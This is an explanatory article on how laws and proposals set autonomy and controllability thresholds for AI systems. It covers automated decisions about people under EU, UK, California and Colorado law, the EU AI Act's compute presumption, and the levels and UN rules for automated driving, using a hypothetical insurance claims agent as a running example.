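# Autonomy and Controllability Thresholds in AI Regulation

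## What an autonomy or controllability threshold is

An autonomy threshold is a cut-off, in a law or a proposal for one, that puts an AI system in a stricter class because it acts without a human. A controllability threshold does the same for a system that people may be unable to direct or stop. The stricter class brings extra duties, such as testing before release or providing a trained supervisor, and some proposals would impose a ban. Legislators, regulators and scholars have set or proposed such cut-offs for automated decisions about people, for cars and aircraft, for weapons and for the largest general-purpose AI models. The newest proposals concern AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a payment system to pursue a goal over several steps.

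Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found that the field has no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy. Companies also define "agent" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which focuses on completing tasks independently for a user, with Anthropic's, which focuses on a language model directing its own process and tool use. A legislator who writes "autonomous" into a statute therefore has to define the word.

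A hypothetical insurer has an AI agent that reads claims, checks them against the policy and works out what to pay. In version (a), the agent drafts a decision, and a claims handler approves, changes or rejects it. In version (b), the agent settles small claims alone, say up to €500, and passes the rest to a handler. In version (c), it decides every claim and no handler sees the file. All three versions use the same model, with the same training and skill, and differ only in what the agent is permitted to do.

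### The five parts of a threshold

To write a law that covers version (c) but not version (a), a legislature has to specify the property it wants to regulate, a measure of that property, a cut-off on the measure, who classifies the system, and the legal consequences.

The property might be that people lose money or treatment through decisions no person has considered. Nobody can determine this by inspecting the machine, so the legislature needs a measure, perhaps the share of claims that close without a handler opening the file. The cut-off could be half of all claims, or even a single claim. The insurer, the firm that sold it the agent, an outside auditor or a public authority would have to count these claims. The legal consequence might be a duty to register the system or to offer every customer a human review.

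Small choices here change which systems fall in the class. Suppose small claims make up 80% of the insurer's files and 20% of its payouts. A cut-off at half the files covers version (b), but a cut-off at half the money does not, though both rules address much the same worry. It also matters who classifies the system, because an insurer that grades itself has a reason to count a handler's click as a review.

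The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a voluntary scheme from July 2026 for organisations to grade the agents they build for themselves, shows how much the cut-off rule alone can affect the result. The user scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the top of three risk tiers, whatever its average. On authority to act, advisory work scores 1 and full authority to execute transactions scores 3, so version (b) would probably join version (c) in the top tier despite its €500 limit. Regulated data also scores 3, so even the drafting version (a) goes to the top tier if the claims contain legally protected medical records. Liu and colleagues sensibly chose the rule so that an average could not hide one grave risk, but for a health insurer the tier no longer separates the three versions. Because the scheme is voluntary,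 its tiers carry recommended controls rather than legal consequences.

### Three readings of autonomy

People use "autonomy" for what a system can do unaided (capability), what its operator lets it do without asking (permission), and what it does in practice (use). Much confusion in the policy debate comes from switching between these meanings.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. To show this, it describes five versions of an agent. All five use the same model, tools and computer, and receive the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, but the user has a smaller role in each successive version.

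How much an agent may do without human input can depend on a single configuration setting. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes one such setting in AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. On "always", the agent seeks a person's input after every step. On "terminate", it continues until it receives a command to end, and on "never", it does not wait for anyone once it has started. The underlying language model can be the same in all three cases. Cihon and colleagues warn that one agent in a system may consult the user while running several others that never do, so a human-input step somewhere in the code is weak evidence of human oversight.

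The closest real parallel to the claims agent comes from ExxonMobil. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two five-step ladders that the company uses together, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do. An agent's capability limits how much permission it can have, but the company may give it less. One of the company's agents finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, works out the cause and launches a repair job. It is on the fourth capability step, but the company runs it on the third permission step, where a supervisor monitors the work and approves consequential actions, because an unchecked repair job could corrupt the data systems that depend on it. Zheng and colleagues note that the company could also move the agent down to the second step, where it only recommends repairs, and back up later without reassessing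 its capability. This is the same change as moving between versions (a) and (b) of the claims agent. The account is the company's own and covers two systems. It shows that capability and permission can be separated in practice, but it gives no figures on whether the lower permission prevented any errors, so it doesn't show how much the separation improves safety.

The autonomy an AI system exercises in use can be observed, and it may be more or less than is permitted. In a study of its coding agent Claude Code, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that its own staff's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company concluded that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". Digital Watch's *AI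 agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports the same finding for real-world use generally, comparing it with capability tests such as those of METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task an AI system can complete. The staff figures come from one company's employees using its own product. Fewer interventions could mean that staff had good reason to trust the agent more or that they were watching it less closely, though the rising success rate favours the first explanation.

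A system can also be used with more autonomy than its paperwork allows. If a handler in version (a) has four hundred drafts to approve in a day and approves them all unread, the insurer is in practice running something very close to version (c), even though its paperwork describes version (a).

Each reading therefore gives a legislator a different rule. A rule based on capability puts all three versions in the same class, including the one where a handler works carefully through every file. A rule based on permission separates them and is easy to check, but it misses the handler with four hundred drafts. A rule based on use would catch that handler, but it needs logs, somebody to inspect them, and a system already in operation, so it may come too late to prevent harm.

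### Why controllability does not belong to the system alone

Controllability is whether a named person can direct, correct and stop a system soon enough to affect the outcome. Engineers can build in part of it with a stop function, a readable log and a way to undo the last action. The rest depends on who is monitoring the system and where it operates.

How much autonomy a system is allowed depends partly on its setting. Zheng and colleagues compare an AI agent that commits changes to a software repository, where a programmer can restore the earlier version, with one that generates and executes commands for an industrial chemical process, where nobody can undo them. ExxonMobil's second system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who face about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. The company rates it as able to carry out tasks but allows it only to advise. Equipment of the wrong size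 can't be corrected once a crew has installed it down the well, and engineers often have no independent record to check the system's answer against. The data-repair agent got more freedom largely because people can verify its output and reverse its repairs.

The overseer matters as much. Lassiter and Bent report a user study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. A working stop button is little help to a person who doesn't know when to press it, lacks the authority to press it, or has too many other screens to watch.

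With the same software, handler and monthly check, the insurer can have control of the claims agent in one line of business and lack it in another. If the agent overpays a car repair by €300, the handler can find the error next month and ask for the money back. If it refuses to authorise urgent surgery, finding the error next month is too late. A certificate that describes a model as "controllable" without specifying the overseer or the setting therefore leaves out most of what a regulator would need to know.

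A more autonomous system can also be easier to control. If version (c) has a two-day delay before each decision takes effect, and a team that samples the queue and can freeze it, it may well be easier to correct than version (a), whose handler is exhausted. Laws that count humans in the process will sometimes rank the same two systems in the opposite order from laws that test whether humans can intervene.

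### Where graded scales come from

The practice of grading autonomy in steps predates current technology. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, particularly their manipulators and sensors, and how that control varies with the degree of automation. The report introduced a ten-level scale of automation, from which most later scales derive. The scale gave engineers a measure of automation, but it set no cut-off and carried no legal consequence.

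The weakness of a single ladder is that a machine may do one part of a job entirely and another part not at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The three versions of the claims agent look alike on the first two functions, since the agent always gathers and analyses the file. They differ in who chooses the action and who carries it out. Version (b) has no single grade on these last two functions, because who performs them depends on the size of the claim. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. The handler in version (a), for example, used to assess claims and now checks a machine's assessments, which requires a different kind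 of attention.

Liu and colleagues trace the levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE back to these two works. They take their autonomy scale for agents from Feng and colleagues.

### Autonomy as an entry condition in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not divide autonomy into defined steps. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" which infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system may, but need not, adapt after deployment. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with some capability to work without human intervention. This wording mainly concerns a system's capability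 and design, and does not refer to what a particular customer allows the system to do at a given time.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), autonomy is a necessary condition for being an AI system, but this excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that needs a person to type in the data still passes if it then produces an output that nobody has specified exactly. Drafting versions (a), (b) and (c) all pass on that basis. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but no competing reading would easily exclude version (a).

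Autonomy alone is also not enough to make software an AI system under the Act. Recital 12 excludes software that runs purely on rules people have written for automatic execution. A program hard-coded to pay every claim under €500 with a valid receipt acts without human involvement, but it is not an AI system because it does not infer anything.

The Act's stricter duties mostly depend on properties other than autonomy. The European Commission explains in its published Q&A on the Act that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but the Commission's summary of that entry does not mention settling claims. The degree of autonomy matters later, when the provider designs human oversight and other safeguards. The guidelines call it an important consideration at that stage but set no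 numbered levels for it.

### Proxy thresholds and training compute

When the property of concern is hard to measure, a legislature can use a proxy threshold, which puts the cut-off on something easy to measure that stands in for that property. The €500 limit in version (b) is an example, with the amount of money standing in for the stakes. This works tolerably for cracked windscreens, but if the agent may refuse small claims as well as pay them, it fails for a €40 prescription that a patient cannot do without.

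The best-known proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models estimates this as about six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after roughly 17 trillion tokens. Training compute is appealing partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

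The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risks" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's examples of these risks include help with chemical or biological attacks and models that escape human control, so training compute serves as a proxy for loss of control, among other things. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack.

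The threshold is a proxy, so it misclassifies some models, and the Act provides ways to correct this. If a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, its provider can ask the Commission to lift the presumption. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII, and can adjust the threshold as technology changes. The threshold therefore serves as a first filter, and the Commission makes the harder judgement afterwards. How well this works depends on what the Commission knows about the models the threshold misclassifies.

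Even with corrections of that kind, compute does not measure what a system is permitted to do. When the insurer removes the handler and moves from version (a) to version (c), the claims agent still runs on the same model, with the same FLOP figure.

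## Decisions about people: how much human involvement keeps a system out of the stricter class

If an insurer removes the claims handler from a decision, that can change how laws on automated decisions about people classify its system, even though the model stays the same. Several of these laws take a system out of the stricter class if a person plays a large enough part in the decision. They differ on how large that part has to be, and Colorado's newest law instead classifies systems mainly by how much the machine influences the decision.

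### "Solely" automated decisions under the GDPR

The oldest of these thresholds is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, explains "automated" as "without human intervention" in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

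The right works as a ban, so a company can breach it even if the person affected never complains. A company may still let a machine decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data or other sensitive data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

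The insurer could try the contract exception for version (c) of its claims agent, in which no handler sees the file. A decision on each claim is plainly necessary, but if the exception requires that deciding without a handler be necessary too, an insurer that ran version (a) last year, with a handler approving each draft, would struggle to show that. Either way, the exception isn't enough if the claims contain medical records.

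Article 22 does not specify how much a human has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. On a literal reading, one click by a handler would be enough, which would make the threshold very easy to avoid.

### A credit score as a decision

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a related way around Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The agency told her the score and broadly described its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she sued the authority.

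SCHUFA's argument has some force, because a probability that somebody will repay a loan doesn't refuse anyone anything. The judges nevertheless worked through the three conditions of Article 22 and found that the score met them all:

1. There has to be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour.
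3. The effect has to be legal or similarly significant. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

Producing a credit score is itself the automated decision when the score "plays a determining role" in granting credit. The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it would not be the decision-maker, and the bank would have to explain a score whose workings it generally doesn't know.

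The judges treated the scoring as automated in its own right. They used the banks' reliance on the score to establish that it had a significant effect, and did not decide whether a bank employee who follows the score nearly every time is making a human decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* goes further than the ruling. It says that banks followed the scores for almost all credit decisions, even if humans were involved, and that this was enough to make the scores solely automated decisions.

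The ruling does not settle version (a) of the claims agent. Suppose the insurer buys a fraud score from an outside firm and refuses almost every claim that scores badly. The firm's scoring would very likely count as a decision under the ruling. In version (a), the insurer's own agent writes the drafts, so the argument about a gap in protection is weaker, since the insurer is responsible for both the draft and the final answer. A policyholder could still argue that a draft which handlers approve in almost all cases is already the decision, because the CJEU read "decision" broadly.

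The ruling also leaves unclear how strongly a bank has to rely on a score. Reliance in "almost all cases" was enough in this dispute, but the judges set no percentage. A bank that refuses seven in ten low scorers, after an employee has looked at each application, can't tell from the ruling whether its credit agency's scoring falls in the stricter class.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

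The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so the insurer can no longer rely on a bare click. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

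The same section relaxed the consequences of crossing the threshold. A company may now fully automate most significant decisions, but it must inform the people affected, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. A restriction close to the old ban remains for decisions that use sensitive data, so version (c) stays difficult for a health insurer but becomes much easier for a motor insurer.

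Two further tests in section 80 apply to public bodies. When the police and other law enforcement bodies take a fully automated decision, they can skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A handler who approves four hundred drafts a day without reading them still has that opportunity with each one, so those decisions are not "entirely automated". The general UK test instead depends on what the human actually contributes.

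Guidance has started to explain what "meaningful" human review requires. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report that London's local-government innovation office produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review should be timely, meaningful and competent, not merely token. It notes that under UK law, review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that in many cases an organisation must provide review even when the decision is not. A council that keeps a person involved may therefore still have to provide review.

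### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency went further and specified what the human has to do. Its rules, adopted under the state's consumer privacy law, took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes New CCPA Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments*.

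The rules apply to technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition: a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer meets all of these conditions:

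- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A claims handler can fail any one of the three. A handler who doesn't know whether "92% match" refers to the policy wording or the likelihood of fraud fails the first. The handler with four hundred unread drafts fails the second. A handler who understands the file and reads it carefully, but is only allowed to forward disagreements to a manager who never answers, fails the third.

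The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defined a wider class, which also included technology that executes a decision or substantially facilitates human decision-making. Version (a) would probably have come under the second category even with a diligent handler, because the system does most of the work by writing the draft. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025, after what Faegre Drinker describes as broad criticism. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that it also deleted wording in the risk assessment rules about evaluating the need for human involvement.

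Meeting the three conditions is worth some money to a business because it avoids other duties. Mondaq lists these as notice before use, access to an explanation and, in general, an opt-out, with limited exceptions that include offering a human appeal. Reviewers need training and explicit authority, so qualifying reviews will probably fall to relatively senior people, according to the National Law Review. The insurer therefore has to choose between paying such people to read files and accepting the duties. Having a handler merely click through the files would be cheapest, but the conditions are meant to stop that from counting as human involvement.

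California's rules cover more kinds of software than the EU's AI Act. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to artificial intelligence from the draft, and one commenter feared that companies would then describe their algorithms as AI to escape the rules. The agency disagreed because the definition covers any technology that replaces human decision-making. A hard-coded claims program, which the AI Act leaves out, can therefore fall into California's stricter class.

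The subject matter is narrower. Mondaq lists lending, housing, employment, education and health care as the decision areas, but not insurance. A dispute over a car repair probably falls outside the rules whoever decides it. Refusing to authorise surgery is more plausibly a health care decision, though the insurer could argue that it decides about payment and the hospital decides about treatment.

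### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado has moved away from basing its rules on whether a human took part in a decision. Its AI Act of 2024 regulated "high-risk" systems and required their users to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

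Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* places a system in the regulated class if someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. The quality of the human review makes no difference at this stage. Version (a) crosses the threshold even if the handler reads every page, because the handler starts from a recommended payment.

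The insurer might point to the exemption for tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, draft or present information for human review of administrative work. This would probably fail, because a draft decision that includes a payment figure is a recommendation. A neighbouring exemption covers summaries only if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The insurer could qualify by changing the product so that the agent assembles the file and the handler works out the payment unaided. That would change who makes the decision, and it would cost much more than adding a click.

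A company whose system falls in the stricter class must tell people that it uses the system. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the system played. That person can ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate data and for a "meaningful human review", although the company must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

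This resembles California's list, but in Colorado a competent reviewer doesn't take the system out of the stricter class, as one would in California. Instead, the person affected can ask for a competent reviewer after the decision. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation.

Colorado's statute protects insurance customers less than its scope suggests. It covers claims adjudication, but it treats insurers already subject to a state law on algorithms and predictive models as compliant in their insurance business. The claims agent can therefore cross the threshold in all three versions without creating any new duties for such an insurer towards its policyholders.

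### Exemptions in Article 6(3) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act begins with a list of high-risk uses, and Article 6(3) takes some systems back out. The exemption is for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system has to meet one of four conditions, and each concerns what its provider intends it to do:

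- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of something a human has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment on the list, such as indexing or translating a file.

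Only the third condition mentions human review. Having a person approve the output at the end does not take a system out of the high-risk class, so the provider has to argue that the system's task is small. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it.

The one exception to this exemption is a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk, however modest its task. Sorting and preparing files can easily turn into evaluating people. An agent that puts hospital invoices in date order is not profiling anyone, but it would be if it also flagged claimants as likely to exaggerate, even if a handler made every decision that followed.

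The exemption for preparatory tasks is mostly consistent with SCHUFA, where the CJEU refused to treat a credit score as merely preparatory, warning that this would let companies circumvent Article 22. Credit scoring is profiling, so it can't use the exemption. The two rules could still diverge for an agent that prepares a file without evaluating the person but leaves out a document that would have changed the result.

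Article 6(3) probably doesn't apply to the claims agent, because settling claims is not on the high-risk list. If the insurer used the same agent for a listed use, such as pricing health cover from applicants' medical histories, the agent would be profiling them, so all three versions would be high-risk. Adding or removing a handler would not change the classification in either case.

### The claims agent under each test

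The table compares how the tests apply to a claim about urgent surgery. It assumes that the decision is significant enough under each privacy law and concerns a subject that California covers, and it leaves out Colorado's special treatment of insurers.

| Test | (a), handler reads each draft | (a), handler approves unread | (b), €500 limit | (c), no handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably outside | Disputed | Inside for claims settled alone | Inside |
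| UK, general test | Outside | Inside | Inside for claims settled alone | Inside |
| California | Outside | Inside | Inside for claims settled alone | Inside |
| Colorado | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| AI Act high-risk list | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Colorado and California differ on version (a), where the handler is careful. California's regulator in effect assumes that a good reviewer removes the risk, while Colorado's legislature thinks the customer should know about the machine's recommendation regardless. California's position is reasonable because a customer whose claim a competent person has examined needs less protection, and customers would soon stop reading notices about every piece of software. Colorado's is also reasonable, because the customer usually can't see how carefully the handler worked, and a company can easily escape a duty that depends on its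 own view of its handlers.

Under the GDPR, the UK test and California's rules, version (b) is only partly in the stricter class, because classification depends on how the insurer reaches each decision. The same agent is in the class for a €400 refusal but outside it for a €4,000 refusal, if the handler does the job properly. This pattern is odd if the aim is to concentrate on high stakes. The requirement that a decision be significant partly corrects it by excluding trivial cases, but €400 matters to plenty of patients.

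### The reviewer who only approves

Versions (a) and (c) differ only if the handler uses their own judgement. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that people meant to make the final decision will at some point start rubber-stamping the AI's suggestions. They cite experimental research on over-reliance but do not measure the effect themselves. They think the regulated firm remains responsible for countering this risk through training and the way it organises the work.

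How the work is organised may matter more than how handlers are trained. A handler who reviews 400 drafts in an eight-hour day, without a break, has 72 seconds for each. That might be enough time to compare a photograph of a cracked windscreen with an invoice, but it is not enough to read the medical records behind a request for surgery, so even a well-trained handler with full authority would fail California's second condition on most health claims. A regulator could establish this from staffing figures and the system's logs, without having to work out what the handler was thinking.

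Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence is useful for the same reason, since the logs should record whether the handler opened the medical file. The ban on defaulting to the system's output is harder to enforce. A handler who agrees with the agent 98% of the time may be approving its output without review, or the agent may be right 98% of the time. As the agent improves, honest review and no review produce increasingly similar agreement rates. The banks' near-automatic refusals in SCHUFA showed how much the score mattered, but they would not by themselves show that bank staff had failed to consider the applications.

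The insurer could test the review better by slipping twenty files with known errors into the day's four hundred and counting how many the handler catches. If the handler catches only two, the review is nominal, whatever the agreement rate. Neither California's conditions nor Colorado's definition requires such a test, so a company can claim that it has meaningful review without measuring whether the review works.

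Reviewers also have to understand what they are reviewing, which is harder with AI agents built on language models. Reed and colleagues point out that such a model will give a plausible explanation of its reasoning when asked, but the explanation need not reflect how it reached the answer. A handler who finds the agent's stated reasons sensible may still not know the "principal factors" that Colorado's reviewer is supposed to know. The handler can avoid this problem by ignoring the explanation and judging the claim from the file. But that takes about as long as deciding the claim without an agent, so a firm that reviews claims this way loses most of the saving in staff.

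Developers have some of the missing knowledge. Reed and colleagues note that developers may withhold what they know about a system's risks for commercial reasons, so the firm using it may not know what its staff should look for. Colorado's law requires developers to give the companies that use their systems a description of known limitations, along with instructions for monitoring and, where applicable, for meaningful human review. The insurer's handler might then learn, for example, that the agent often misreads handwritten referrals, and spend the 72 seconds on those.

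Reviewing fewer decisions would help too. If people can ask for a review after a refusal, as in Colorado, reviewers see only contested cases and can give each more time. They also start with a reason to doubt the machine. But this only helps people who ask. A patient waiting for urgent surgery may be too ill to appeal, or may get the right answer too late.

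## Cars and aircraft: who must watch and who must take over

A driver who has to take over from an automated car at motorway speed has a few seconds to do so. Traffic law therefore has to settle in advance who watches the road and who acts when the system can't continue, and a vehicle's legal class depends mostly on those two rules.

### The two lines in SAE's levels

Regulators usually take their vocabulary from the engineering body SAE's J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0, the driver does all the sustained work. The other five levels divide that work as follows.

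| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Acting when the system can't continue | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The first legally important line is between levels 2 and 3. If a lorry drops a ladder on the motorway, the driver of a level 2 car has to notice it, even if the car has steered itself without a mistake for the past hour. In a level 3 car, the system has to detect the ladder, and the person in the driving seat may be reading. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the main international forum on vehicle rules, draws the same line. It classes "driver control assistance systems" as level 2 and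 allows drivers to disengage from driving only at higher levels (UNECE, 2024).

Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, meaning what happens and who acts when the system fails or reaches conditions it can't handle. If heavy snow blinds the sensors of a level 3 car, the car signals the user to take over. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the car is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after that signal. A level 4 car must reach a "minimal risk condition" without the user's help. This usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe, such as the hard shoulder, though a car that has lost most of its steering may only be able to stop in its lane.

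According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which reproduces SAE's division of roles, a level 3 "fallback-ready user" must be receptive to a request to intervene and to relevant vehicle failures. Being receptive takes less attention than monitoring. A person absorbed in a book can still hear an alarm or feel a tyre burst, though someone asleep on the back seat probably can't.

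All levels except 5 apply only within an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a level 3 feature for slow, dense traffic on divided highways, which hands control back to the driver when the traffic clears. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features rather than vehicles, since a feature may be switched off or unavailable. A car can therefore be at level 3 in a traffic jam and at level 2 soon after.

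The level is also a poor measure of capability. A shuttle that drives slowly along one private road with nobody on board is at level 4, while a car that can handle most of a continent's roads under a driver's supervision is at level 2. The car may well be more capable. The levels describe which driving tasks fall to the human and which to the system, so they are more useful to a lawyer deciding whom to hold responsible than to an engineer comparing two products.

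### Regulation 157 and the request to take over

UN Regulation 157 made level 3 a class that manufacturers could get approved. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within certain limits and the driver stays available. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

The regulation originally capped these systems at 60 km/h, which in practice limited them to motorway traffic jams. Germany's expert proposed raising the cap to 130 km/h in September 2020, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that the UN forum adopted the higher limit in June 2022, along with provisions on lane changes and emergency vehicles. The amended text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect on 4 January 2023.

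When the driver must take over again, the system issues a "transition demand". According to UNECE, any on-board screen the driver was using for something else must switch off at that moment, so that it doesn't distract from the warning. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and stops.

The higher limit makes this handover much harder. A car covers about 17 metres a second at 60 km/h and about 36 at 130 km/h. If a driver needs five seconds to put down a phone, look up and understand the scene, the car travels 83 metres at the lower speed and 181 at the higher one. If nobody responds and the car brakes at a steady 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, it needs a further 35 metres or 163 metres respectively. The system has to drive properly for that whole distance after signalling that it can't continue.

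The safety of a level 3 car therefore depends on how well it copes when the driver is slow to take over or doesn't respond at all. If it can keep driving safely until the driver is ready, and stop safely if the driver never is, a slow response adds little danger. If it can't, the design relies on a distracted person reacting within a fixed time, and some people won't. SAE's 2021 revision moved towards the first design. It acknowledged that a level 3 system may perform some of the fallback automatically and that a level 4 system may alert people in the car, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. That is sensible engineering, but it blurs the line between the two levels. A good level 3 car and a level 4 car may do much the same thing when nobody responds, and differ only in whether the design relies on a response.

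Germany's 2017 amendment to its Road Traffic Act lets a driver turn away from the traffic while an automated system is driving, provided that the driver stays ready to take over when the car asks or when the need is obvious. A second amendment in 2021 allowed vehicles with no driver in approved operating areas, but requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle remotely.

### The UN's global regulation

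In June 2026 the UN vehicle forum approved rules for automated driving systems in general, from level 3 upwards. The rules have not yet taken effect, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), which called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, reported that they would do so in roughly a month. A United Nations notice of 30 July (2026) still describes Regulation 185 as a draft. It will become binding unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so the earliest it can bind them is the end of January 2027.

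The forum voted on the same rules twice because two treaties govern vehicle standards. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report published by CTV News. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Under that agreement, each government starts its own process to adopt the rules, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A government that decides against the rules must give its reason in writing. Until the US process ends, the June vote puts no duty on a manufacturer selling only in the United States.

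The EU acted ahead of the forum. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how a manufacturer gets approval for the driving system of a fully automated vehicle.

Regulation 185 requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, but it doesn't reduce this standard to a list of pass-or-fail manoeuvres. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer has to support it with simulation, track tests and road trials.

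Everybody can see whether a car passed a fixed test, but a manufacturer can tune the car to pass it. A safety case can address the situations that a particular system handles badly in a particular city, but somebody has to judge the argument, and two national authorities may judge it differently. These differences matter more under mutual recognition, because a car approved by the most lenient authority can be sold in every country that applies the regulation.

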